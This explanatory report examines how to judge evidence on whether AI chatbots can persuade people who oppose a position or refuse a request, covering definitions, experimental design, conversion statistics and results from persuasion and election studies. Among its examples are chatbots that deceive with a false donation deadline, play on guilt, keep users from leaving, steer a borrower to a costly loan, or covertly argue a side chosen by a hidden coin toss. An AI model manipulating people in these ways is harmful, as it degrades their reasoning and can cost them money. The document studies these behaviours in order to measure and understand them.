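# Can AI talk people into what they do not want? How to judge the evidence on persuasion and unwilling targets

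## What it means to persuade someone who does not want the outcome

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what a person believes or does. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write fluent replies, and the persuading mostly happens in a typed chat. In randomised experiments, these chatbots have argued for policies, election candidates, petitions and charities, and in many of the experiments people moved, on average, towards the chatbot's position. But that average combines people who were already half convinced with people who had made up their minds against the position. It doesn't show how far the chatbot moved the second group, which anyone worried about manipulation needs to know.

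Suppose a woman earns a £1 bonus in a paid online survey and declines to give any of it to a children's charity. She then spends seven minutes typing with a chatbot about the charity's work, and when asked again, she gives 40p. The chatbot may have overcome her refusal, or she might have given something when asked a second time anyway. Whether the chatbot manipulated her depends on what it wrote.

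The woman is invented, but real experiments come close to her situation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions in conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking it over with a chatbot or another person, or without any advice. The invented case adds an explicit "no" at the start. Neither of the two Hackenburg experiments recruited only people who had already refused.

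### Five kinds of unwillingness

An unwilling target is a person who, before the persuasion begins, opposes the position, declines the request, prefers another option or wants to end the contact. People can also end up somewhere they would not want to be without ever having objected, which makes five kinds in all:

- Opposing a position: a voter thinks a new tax is a bad idea, and a chatbot argues for it.
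- Refusing a request: a survey participant says no to a donation, and the chatbot goes on asking.
- Preferring another option: a supporter of one candidate talks to a chatbot that campaigns for the rival.
- Wanting to end the contact: a user types goodbye, and the app replies with a reason to stay.
- Being led unknowingly to a harmful choice: a borrower asks an assistant for a cheap loan, and it steers him to an expensive one.

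Opposition is a matter of degree, and researchers usually measure it on a scale. A person can oppose an outcome without knowing that anyone is trying to change their mind. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. They were not told about this attempt to persuade them, which they might have wanted to resist.

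A refusal is narrower, because it is an explicit no to a specific request, but it can still be hard to tell how firm it is. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reproduces a dialogue in which a person is interested in donating but doubts how much of the money reaches the cause. When the persuader asks whether they have now decided to give, they answer, "No, you may not draw that conclusion yet." Some turns later, they give 50 cents. Someone who counts that "no" as a refusal would record a success for persuasion, but it can also be read as "not yet" from a hesitant donor who later decided to give.

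Preference involves a comparison. A voter can like both candidates and still have a favourite, so a small push may change the choice without changing much of what the voter believes. It also matters what such experiments measure. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a newspaper report on experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, quotes the researcher David Rand's caution that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". An intention is a stated outcome, something people say they think, prefer or plan, while an acted outcome is something they do, such as signing, paying or buying.

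People can want to end a conversation without objecting to its subject. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop the chat after the second turn (a turn is one message from the participant and one reply). Their results therefore describe people who were free to leave, and cannot show what happens when a persuader keeps talking after someone says goodbye.

The borrower with the expensive loan differs from all the others because he may never have said no. He asked for help, got an answer and took it, so a researcher who counts overturned refusals would miss him. To count him, the researcher needs an independent standard of what is good for him, and setting one is harder than recording an objection. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of calorie tracking, which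 may bring one user to a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of case, which tested with 233 people whether AI systems can steer users towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

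Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, add that the person must be able, at least in theory, to resist it. They count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. The dispute is mostly about labels, but it affects the meaning of a headline like "AI is persuasive", which can include lying under the broad definition but not under Simon's.

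El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also work in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Because the definition concerns outputs, it can be applied without settling whether a language model intends anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same work but describes manipulation as deliberately getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason. With a chatbot, whoever wrote its instructions may be the one acting deliberately.

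The related terms are easiest to tell apart in the donation case.

| Term | How it works | In the donation case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons | The chatbot gives accurate figures on what 50p pays for |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or impairs reasoning | It plays on guilt until she stops weighing the question |
| Deception (a special case of manipulation) | Causes false beliefs | It invents a sponsor who will double gifts made before midnight |
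| Coercion | Removes the real possibility of refusing | It threatens to withhold her survey pay |
| Nudging | Rearranges how the options appear | The form arrives with 50p already filled in |

The categories overlap more than the table shows. Akbulut and colleagues separate nudging from manipulation, yet El-Sayed and colleagues list default settings among the mechanisms of AI persuasion that deserve scrutiny, next to anchoring, in which a first figure influences how people judge later ones. They also list threats as a manipulative strategy, although a threat is the standard tool of coercion. In their account, manipulation differs from coercion in being covert, though they acknowledge that philosophers dispute this condition. A single conversation often combines categories, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about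 his body in the same session.

Even so, the distinction matters in practice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares how different tests rank the same fifteen models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56. The three tests of manipulation correlated with the rational tests at 0.06 and with each other at 0.03. A model's scores on rational persuasion tests, or on other manipulation tests, are therefore a poor guide to its score on a given manipulation test.

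These definitions involve two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when influence interferes with a person's reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage that results, such as lost money or poor health. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm, while rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. In their example, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

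Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. They measure outcome harm by efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after the conversation. Both measures are proxies. They call the second persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a manipulative cue or to a good reason.

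### Two hard cases

Suppose the woman in the survey declined because she believed that charities spend most of their income on themselves. The chatbot shows her accurate accounts for this charity, and she checks them, finds that she was wrong and gives 40p. The chatbot overturned her refusal, but the definitions don't count this as manipulation, because she changed her mind on good evidence. Calling her a victim just because she first said no would imply that nobody may question a first answer.

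Some such cases remain unsettled even when the AI says only true things. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an experiment, which The Insider describes in a Russian news report, *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Fifty professional data analysts worked with an AI agent and had to choose several times between two defensible methods. A hidden coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and its instructions forbade it to mislead. Analysts who had already stated a view changed it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. The agent's arguments were honest by the rule against misleading. But Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and the analysts did not know that a coin had picked the agent's side. The same worry applies to a charity chatbot that states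 only true things but omits any that count against giving. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways of altering a person's choice environment.

Suppose a man in the same survey has not refused to give, because nobody has asked him yet, and has no strong feelings about the charity. The chatbot falsely tells him that a sponsor will double all gifts made before midnight. He gives 50p, learns the truth a week later and says he is glad he gave anyway. By the definitions above, the chatbot still manipulated him, because it misrepresented the facts and used a false deadline to hurry him.

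If he endorses the gift once he knows about the lie, it is hard to say what outcome harm he suffered. (If he endorsed it while still believing in the sponsor, his approval would rest on the same falsehood as the gift, and we would learn very little from it.) The process harm remains, because he was still tricked, even if he forgives the trick or is better off for it. El-Sayed and colleagues follow the philosopher Robert Noggle in calling manipulation wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, even when other considerations outweigh it.

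Overturning a refusal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The woman changed her answer without being manipulated, while the chatbot manipulated a man who had never refused. A count of overturned refusals is still useful because it shows how much resistance a chatbot can overcome, but someone has to read the conversations to learn whether it did so fairly.

### How a persuasion experiment runs

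Most of the experiments follow the same five steps. Researchers first ask where each person stands before trying to persuade anyone, because without this baseline they could not later identify who had been unwilling. In the donation study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how willing they were to donate, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which gets no persuasion or a different kind. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, generosity and everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation. The comparison also accounts for people who would have changed their answer anyway, such as a participant who said no in a hurry and then reconsidered.

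The meaning of a result depends on what the control group did. In both Hackenburg experiments, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison measures persuasion against no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards to flip over that favored one side, as the chatbot did, so their comparison measures what an AI conversation adds over one-sided reading. The same chatbot could therefore show a modest effect in their design and a large one when compared with no persuasion.

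After the conversation, researchers may measure the outcome by repeating the baseline question or by offering a real choice. How they count the outcome matters. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and completed the signature, so saying "yes, I would sign" was not enough.

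The last step is the debrief, in which researchers explain the purpose of the study and correct anything untrue they told participants. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the non-profit organisations, investment funds and food supplements in their tasks, and they ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. Such a study is also limited in what it can show because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause real harm and instead measure small losses and commitments as indicators of larger ones.

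### Reading the results

In a hypothetical experiment, 400 people have all refused to donate. Half then talk to a persuasive chatbot, and half chat about gardening. When asked again, 30 of the 200 people in the chatbot group donate, as do 20 of the 200 in the control group.

The rates are 15% and 10%, so the effect is 5 percentage points (pp). The chatbot also raised donations by 50% relative to the 10% rate, but that figure sounds far bigger and doesn't show how few people gave. Out of every hundred people who had refused, the chatbot persuaded about five who would not otherwise have given.

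Percentage points can also measure something other than a share of people. When the outcome is an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 5 pp means the average answer moved five points, which could happen without anyone changing sides. In the Save the Children experiment, the unit was a share of the £1 bonus, so one point meant one extra penny per participant on average.

An odds ratio compares the same two groups by dividing the odds of an event in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of people to whom the event happened divided by the number to whom it did not. They are 30 to 170, or about 0.18, in the chatbot group and 20 to 180, or about 0.11, in the control group, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. A ratio of 1.0 would mean that the chatbot had no effect, and a ratio below 1.0 would mean that it made the event less likely. Akbulut and colleagues report their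 results as odds ratios, including for the odds that people who began on the opposite side end up on the chatbot's side.

Converting an odds ratio into a number of people requires knowing the rate in the control group. If 10% of the control group donated, a ratio of 1.6 means about 5 more donors in every hundred people. The same ratio means about 11 more if 50% of the control group donated, and fewer than one more if 1% did.

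Chance affects all of these figures, because another 400 people would have given slightly different answers. A 95% interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the imagined experiment, the interval around 5 pp runs from roughly −1.5 to 11.5 pp. It includes zero, so these data fit a chatbot that has no effect as well as they fit one that wins over more than a tenth of refusers. With 2,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the interval would narrow to between about 3 and 7 pp, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. Sample size is a particular problem for evidence on unwilling people, because they are often only part of the sample. An experiment with thousands of participants can estimate the average effect precisely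 and still leave a wide interval around the effect on the few hundred who had said no.

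## How to measure whether a refusal has been overturned

To test whether persuasion can overturn a refusal, a researcher can first make a request and record who refuses. She then randomly assigns the refusers to either a persuasive chatbot or a chat about something neutral, and makes the same request again. Months later, she contacts both groups to see whether the new answers lasted and whether anyone regrets them. Each step prevents a specific mistake, but the AI experiments closest to this design all omit part of it.

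### From the first no to the follow-up

In the charity case, a person has a £1 bonus and is asked to give 50p of it. The request has to be specific and the money real, because people can only refuse what they have been asked for. A willingness score like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment does not show a refusal, because a person who answers 20 out of 100 might well give 50p if asked.

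Researchers then have to record the refusal in both groups before any persuasion starts. Cheung entered people in a lottery for £97 and let them decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. People who were about to get advice first stated a non-binding preference, while those without advice went straight to their final decision. This design allows a comparison of final decisions between the groups, but not between the refusers in each group, because nobody can tell which people in the no-advice group would have started with a no. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute, because someone who has just changed their mind may misremember how opposed they were. Offering "not now" as a separate answer also helps, because otherwise hesitant donors are counted as refusers and make refusers look easier to persuade.

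Randomising everybody, rather than only the refusers, is a fairly small mistake if the initial refusals are recorded. The researcher can pick out the refusers later, and they will have been randomly divided between the groups, but she will have fewer of them to compare. In the donation experiment, 1,528 people talked to the persuasive AI and only 341 had the neutral chat. If 30% of each group had refused at the start, the control group would have about 100 refusers. Even if 20% of refusers agreed after the AI and 12% after the neutral chat, the interval around the difference would run from roughly 1 to 15 percentage points. If willingness was measured on a scale rather than as a yes or no, she could also try several definitions of "unwilling" and report whichever gave the most striking result, unless she had fixed the definition in advance.

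The control group's neutral chat should last about as long as the persuasive one, so that both groups have equal time to reconsider their first answer. Without the neutral chat, a researcher would attribute every change of mind to the chatbot, whatever caused it. One-sided information cards, like those of Akbulut and colleagues, would be a worse control because they might overturn some refusals themselves.

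The second request should match the first in wording, amount and stakes. If the researcher asks for 50p and then for 10p, a person may agree only because the amount is smaller. Some refusers may also leave during the chat because they find the chatbot pushy, and dropping them from the count would make the group look more persuadable than it was. If 500 refusers begin the chat, 50 leave and 100 agree, the rate is 20% of those who started but 22% of those who stayed. The simplest safeguard is to count everyone who leaves as still refusing.

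Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in this way across their four experiments, and in two of them the losses differed between groups. They therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the result could shift if the extra people in the group with fewer losses had all been unusually easy, or unusually hard, to persuade. The AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

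A follow-up shows whether someone agreed only on impulse. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of the AI conversation on how much they donated. But someone can be glad they gave the first 50p and still not want to give again, so researchers should ask about regret separately, preferably while offering a refund, so that they see what participants do as well as what they say. They should ask both groups, since some people who changed their minds without persuasion will also regret it. They should also expect missing responses. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 of 4,055 participants (about 69%) answered the follow-up survey, and people who feel tricked may be among the least likely to return.

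### Why some refusers agree without persuasion

If a researcher asks a group of refusers the same question twice, some will say yes the second time with no persuasion in between. Part of this is noise, because people misread questions and click the wrong button, and many have no settled view to report.

When a researcher asks again only the people who refused, random changes in their answers can look like persuasion. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 600 would never give and 400 are so undecided that they answer yes or no at random. At the first request, 200 say yes and 800 say no. When the researcher asks those 800 again, the 600 firm refusers still say no, but half of the 200 undecided people say yes. She counts 100 "conversions", or 12.5%, although nobody's willingness to give has changed. If she had also asked the 200 who first agreed, 100 of them would have refused, and the total number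 of yeses would still be 200. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, because chance put some of them in the group.

Some people will also give 50p just to end the matter, because saying no twice feels ruder than saying it once. Others guess what the researcher hopes to see and do it, which psychologists call a demand effect.

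Comparing against a neutral chat controls for noise and regression to the mean, because random assignment spreads people who answer arbitrarily evenly over both groups. It also controls for the awkwardness of a repeated request, since both groups face one. It controls less well for participants guessing what the researcher wants. People who have spent ten minutes hearing about Save the Children have a fair idea which answer would please the researcher, unlike people who have been chatting about gardening, so part of the difference between the groups may come from a wish to please. Using real money helps because participants have to give up 50p to please the researcher.

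Measuring the effect again months later also helps. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects which last for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. Among the participants who returned for the follow-up in their opinion experiments, the AI's effect was 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation and 1.9 points five to ten months later. The argument is a good one for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 was real persuasion that faded and how much was politeness.

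### Second requests between humans

Psychologists have studied second requests for half a century, mostly through a sales trick called the door-in-the-face technique. The requester first asks for something so large that people will refuse, then asks for what he wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues made the technique famous with an experiment published in 1975. Assistants stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 17% agreed. Among students who had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre every week for two years, 50% agreed. Among those who heard about the larger favour but didn't have to refuse it, 25% agreed.

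That experiment had 72 participants, and many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate. But Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated it in Germany and found compliance about as high as in 1975. According to their own account, SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, they approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Some of these people heard a small request before the zoo request, and they agreed to it less often than people who had first turned down the large request. So a second request alone does not explain the effect.

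The typical effect is much smaller than the famous 1975 zoo result. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pools the research and gives a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting a verbal yes, over 89 comparisons. The correlation with what people went on to do is 0.08, over 53 comparisons. The zoo result comes to about 0.35 on the same scale.

These people turned down one request and accepted a smaller one, so they did not reverse a refusal. Because almost anyone would turn down two years of weekly volunteering, the first refusal did not identify students who were reluctant to go to the zoo. The research shows that refusing one request is weak evidence about how someone will answer the next, but not that people give in to something they have already rejected.

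Refusing one request can also make people more likely to refuse the next. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which researchers made a large request and then, on behalf of a different organisation, asked people to answer 30 questions. 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier request. The paper attributes this to self-perception. People learn what they are like partly by watching what they do, so someone who has refused once may come to see himself as a person who refuses. Cialdini and colleagues explained their result by reciprocity, in which the requester backs down and the other person feels obliged to give way in return. In the 1975 experiment, the second organisation had made no earlier request, so it had not backed down from anything. Both findings could therefore be right, and an AI experiment should use the same requester for both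 requests.

Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2020) found that the door-in-the-face effect shrank when the requester treated the first no as acceptable, and grew when the requester treated it as unacceptable. Even a reply such as "No problem, thanks anyway" could therefore affect the second answer, so both groups should see the same on-screen reply to the first refusal. If the chatbot later sounds disappointed, that counts as part of the persuasion, and whoever reads the conversations should look for it.

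The closest human parallel to a persuasive chatbot is a method in which the requester asks "Why not?" and tries to answer the objection. *Don't Take No For An Answer* describes two experiments from 2009 by Boster and colleagues, which compared this method with two other standard techniques and door-in-the-face, in which the requester retreats to a smaller favour after a refusal. The article concludes that dealing well with objections can be more powerful than the standard methods. A language model is well suited to this because it can answer almost any objection within seconds.

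### Gross and net conversion

Suppose 1,000 people have refused to give the 50p, and the computer puts 500 of them in each group. After their conversations, 100 of the 500 who talked with the persuasive AI agree to give it, compared with 60 of the 500 who had the neutral chat.

Gross conversion is the share of refusers who agree after persuasion, here 20%. Net conversion is gross conversion minus the control group's 12%, which gives 8 pp, with a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 12.5 pp. Of the 100 apparent conversions, 60 (60%) would have happened anyway, though with groups of this size that share could plausibly be between about 45% and 80%.

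The subtraction also assumes that the AI put nobody off. Suppose it put off 20 people who would otherwise have agreed. Then only 40 of the 100 who agreed would have done so anyway, so the AI converted 60 people and lost 20. The net figure is still 40 people, or 8 pp. Net conversion is the smallest share of refusers that the AI can have won over, given those two rates, and it can fall below zero if the AI puts off more people than it persuades.

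A gross rate can be high even when the AI had little effect. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's position. That is a gross rate, so estimating the AI's effect requires subtracting the corresponding rate after a neutral chat.

### The cost of a precise answer

Firm refusers may well be harder to move than the people in that example. Suppose 8% of them agree after the AI and 5% after the neutral chat. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, four out of five such experiments would detect it at the conventional 5% level of significance. Those two conventions produce the constant 7.84 in the standard formula. The rest comes from the two rates and the gap between them:

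7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,055 refusers per group

She needs 2,110 refusers in total. If 30% of people refuse the request, she has to recruit about 7,000 people to find them. That is close to the 6,923 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues set out to persuade across all four experiments in their comparison with human experts. If only 70% return for the follow-up, she needs about 10,000 recruits to have the same precision at that stage. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 6.5% against 5%, takes nearly 3,800 refusers per group, or about 25,000 recruits.

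She could save money by making a larger request. If 80% of people refuse it, she needs only about 2,600 recruits. But then most of her refusers are ordinary people who, like the students in Arizona, faced an unreasonable request. A modest request gives her fewer refusers, but they are more likely to be the unwilling people she set out to study.

### The nearest AI experiments

The expense may be one reason nobody seems to have done this with AI. No published experiment has turned up in which people first refused an explicit request and a computer then assigned them to an AI persuader or a control group, though one could exist.

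Of the studies that come close to measuring whether a refusal has been overturned, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) used the most persistent persuader. It tested charity chatbots that expressed different personalities. The researchers programmed them to adapt to people's replies, including sceptical ones, while continuing to advocate for a fictional Wildlife Protection Foundation. Some participants presumably refused during the conversation. But the researchers had assigned the chatbots before anyone could refuse, so a refusal is partly a reaction to the chatbot. A pushy chatbot might provoke refusals from people who would have happily donated if a gentler one had asked, so the people who refused one chatbot would differ from those who refused the other, and comparing them would be misleading.

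| Experiment | What researchers recorded beforehand | Whom they randomised | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Support for the petition and its sponsor, on 7-point scales | Everyone, with about 20% in the control group | Neutral chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Support for the charity and willingness to donate, from 0 to 100 | Everyone | Neutral chat |
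| Cheung | A non-binding preference, in the advice groups only | Everyone | No advice |
| *The Bots of Persuasion* | Past giving and preferred charity | Everyone, before any refusal | Chatbots with other personalities |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Belief, from 0 to 100 | Everyone | One-sided information cards |

The two Hackenburg experiments come closest to measuring whether a refusal has been overturned, because they combine a neutral chat with a measure of willingness or support in every group. A researcher with their data could look separately at people who began near the bottom of the scale. She would learn about reluctance, but would still have to decide how low a score must be to resemble a refusal.

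### When a scale stands in for a refusal

When a study records scores from 0 to 100 instead of refusals, the obvious way to count conversions is to count people who start below 50 and finish above it. Akbulut and colleagues count belief flips of this general kind. This method counts a move from 49 to 51 as a conversion but not a move from 5 to 45, which is twenty times as large.

The conversion rate therefore depends heavily on where people start. A chatbot that moves every opponent by exactly 11 points is equally persuasive with all of them, but it would convert everyone in a group that started between 40 and 49 and no one in a group that started below 39.

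Noise in a person's answers is most likely to be mistaken for a change of mind when their settled view is near the midpoint. Suppose someone's settled view is 45, but her answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 35 and 55. She will answer above 50 about 31% of the time without any persuasion. For a person whose settled view is 20, the chance is about one in a thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this kind of error by averaging three items in their opinion experiments. If the noise in the items were independent, that would cut the first person's chance from 31% to about 19%. It also helps to use a stricter rule, such as counting only moves from below 40 to above 60, and to report the average shift among opponents alongside the share who crossed.

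The ends of the scale cause a different problem. A supporter who starts at 95 can rise by only five points, however good the arguments are. This ceiling effect may have affected Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, who were less favourable than three quarters of the sample, and 3.7 pp for people at the 75th. The researchers caution that people who already agreed may have had less room to move, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI is especially good at persuading sceptics.

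Refusers start at the lowest possible donation, zero. They cannot give less the second time, so any random change in their donations raises the group's average. A before-and-after comparison will therefore show a rise even if the chatbot had no effect. Donations also fail to show some of the harm a chatbot can do, because a refuser who comes away angry still gives nothing. To detect that harm, researchers have to measure something that can still fall, such as the refuser's trust in the charity.

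## Opinions: how far people who start out opposed are moved

Almost anyone can place themselves on an opinion scale, so researchers know much more about people who oppose a policy or a candidate than about people who have refused a request. In experiments on opinions, AI changed the minds of many people who opposed a policy, but far fewer who opposed a famous politician. It seems to do this mainly by making many factual claims very quickly, some of them false.

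### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. In the first three, they asked online participants how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. A computer then connected each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

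Most of the humans had good reason to try hard. Some were ordinary survey workers on a small bonus. The researchers invited others from roughly the top tenth of a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

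| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top tournament performers | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, same prizes | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
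| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance, same prizes | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI raised average agreement by about 13 percentage points (pp) compared with the neutral chat. Its lead over the humans is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals extend only about 1.5 pp either side of each figure in the last column. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, and even the largest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp.

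The canvassers did worse than the debaters, possibly because they are not used to typing to strangers online. These results come from text conversations, and the humans might have done better in speech or face to face.

### Opponents who changed sides

Among participants who opposed the position they were about to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Overall, the share of opponents who switched to support was 16.5 percentage points higher with the AI than with humans (interval 12.9 to 20.1).

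The 48% includes any opponents who would have switched after a neutral chat anyway, and the main text of the paper does not give that share. Every group of human persuaders raised average agreement, so they probably converted at least as many opponents as the neutral chat did. If so, the AI's net conversion was at least about 16 percentage points. It could have been as high as 48 points only if no opponent had switched after the neutral chat, which is very unlikely given how much people's answers vary.

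A rough guess within that range is possible. The random laypeople had the smallest effect on average agreement (4.7 pp) and the coached debaters the largest (9.7 pp). If they also produced the 24% and 34% conversion rates, respectively, each extra point of average effect brings two more converts per hundred opponents. Extending that trend to an effect of zero gives a conversion rate of about 15% for the neutral chat, and therefore a net conversion of about 33 pp for the AI. A trend drawn from two assumed points is weak evidence, and the real rate for the neutral chat could easily be several points higher or lower. Still, the AI probably won over between a sixth and two fifths of the opponents who talked to it, beyond those who would have switched anyway.

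That is a large effect, but the opposition may not have been very firm. Someone just below the midpoint of the scale counts as an opponent, and the debaters had picked positions on which they thought people could be persuaded. Many participants may have had no strong view on the policy until they were asked for one in the survey. The AI's lead over the humans was 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 pp among people who knew more.

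In another study, by Willer and colleagues, people read fixed policy messages written by an AI or by humans, and the AI's messages had their strongest effects on people who already agreed (Stanford University, 2025). A chatbot can ask an opponent what bothers her and respond to it, which a fixed message can't do, so conversation may help more with opponents than with supporters. Neither study tested this explanation by giving opponents the same arguments in both forms, and the two studies also differed in their topics and AI models.

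### Voters and the candidate they opposed

Most people care more about who runs the country than about a particular policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each country, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, so many participants heard arguments for the candidate they opposed. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

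The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Vanguard. In Canada and Poland, voters who started out opposed moved by up to 10 points. Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that about one in 25 Americans switched their choice when asked how they would vote that day, as did roughly one in 10 people in Canada and Poland.

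The supplement to the paper compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so those shares are not simply conversion rates.

| Chatbot argued for | Extra share choosing that candidate, compared with the group that talked to the rival's chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (US) | 3.1 pp | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 2.2 pp | 1.0 to 3.4 |
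| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 pp | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 pp | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 pp | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 pp | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Both groups talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, so each difference adds one chatbot's effect in favour of a candidate to the other's effect against that candidate. If half of all voters favour Carney, and one chatbot raises that to 54% while the other lowers it to 46%, the difference is 8 pp, although each chatbot changed support by only 4 pp.

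Lin and colleagues also report how stated votes changed within one group from before the conversation to after it. The share choosing the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. These figures come closer to the effect of a single chatbot, but there is no neutral chat for comparison. They also reflect more than opponents changing sides. Lin and colleagues suggest that in the US the chatbots mainly changed opponents' preferences and made supporters keener to vote, and that both changes affected stated votes.

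In the US, the rise was about the same among each candidate's supporters and opponents. So after one conversation with a chatbot arguing for the candidate they opposed, perhaps one or two American voters in a hundred said they would switch to that candidate. In Canada, roughly five to seven in a hundred did.

### Why famous candidates are harder to argue for

One likely reason for the smaller American effect is that voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris. A simple model shows why this would matter. Imagine that a person's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything she has heard about him, with each item scored from 0 to 100. She has heard *n* items, with an average score of *m*. A chatbot then adds *k* new items with an average score of *v*, and her opinion moves by:

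*k* × (*v* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Suppose her opinion starts at 20 and the chatbot gives her ten items that score 80. Her opinion rises by 20 points if she had previously heard only 20 items, but by less than three if she had heard 200, even though the chatbot was equally good and she was equally willing to listen in both cases.
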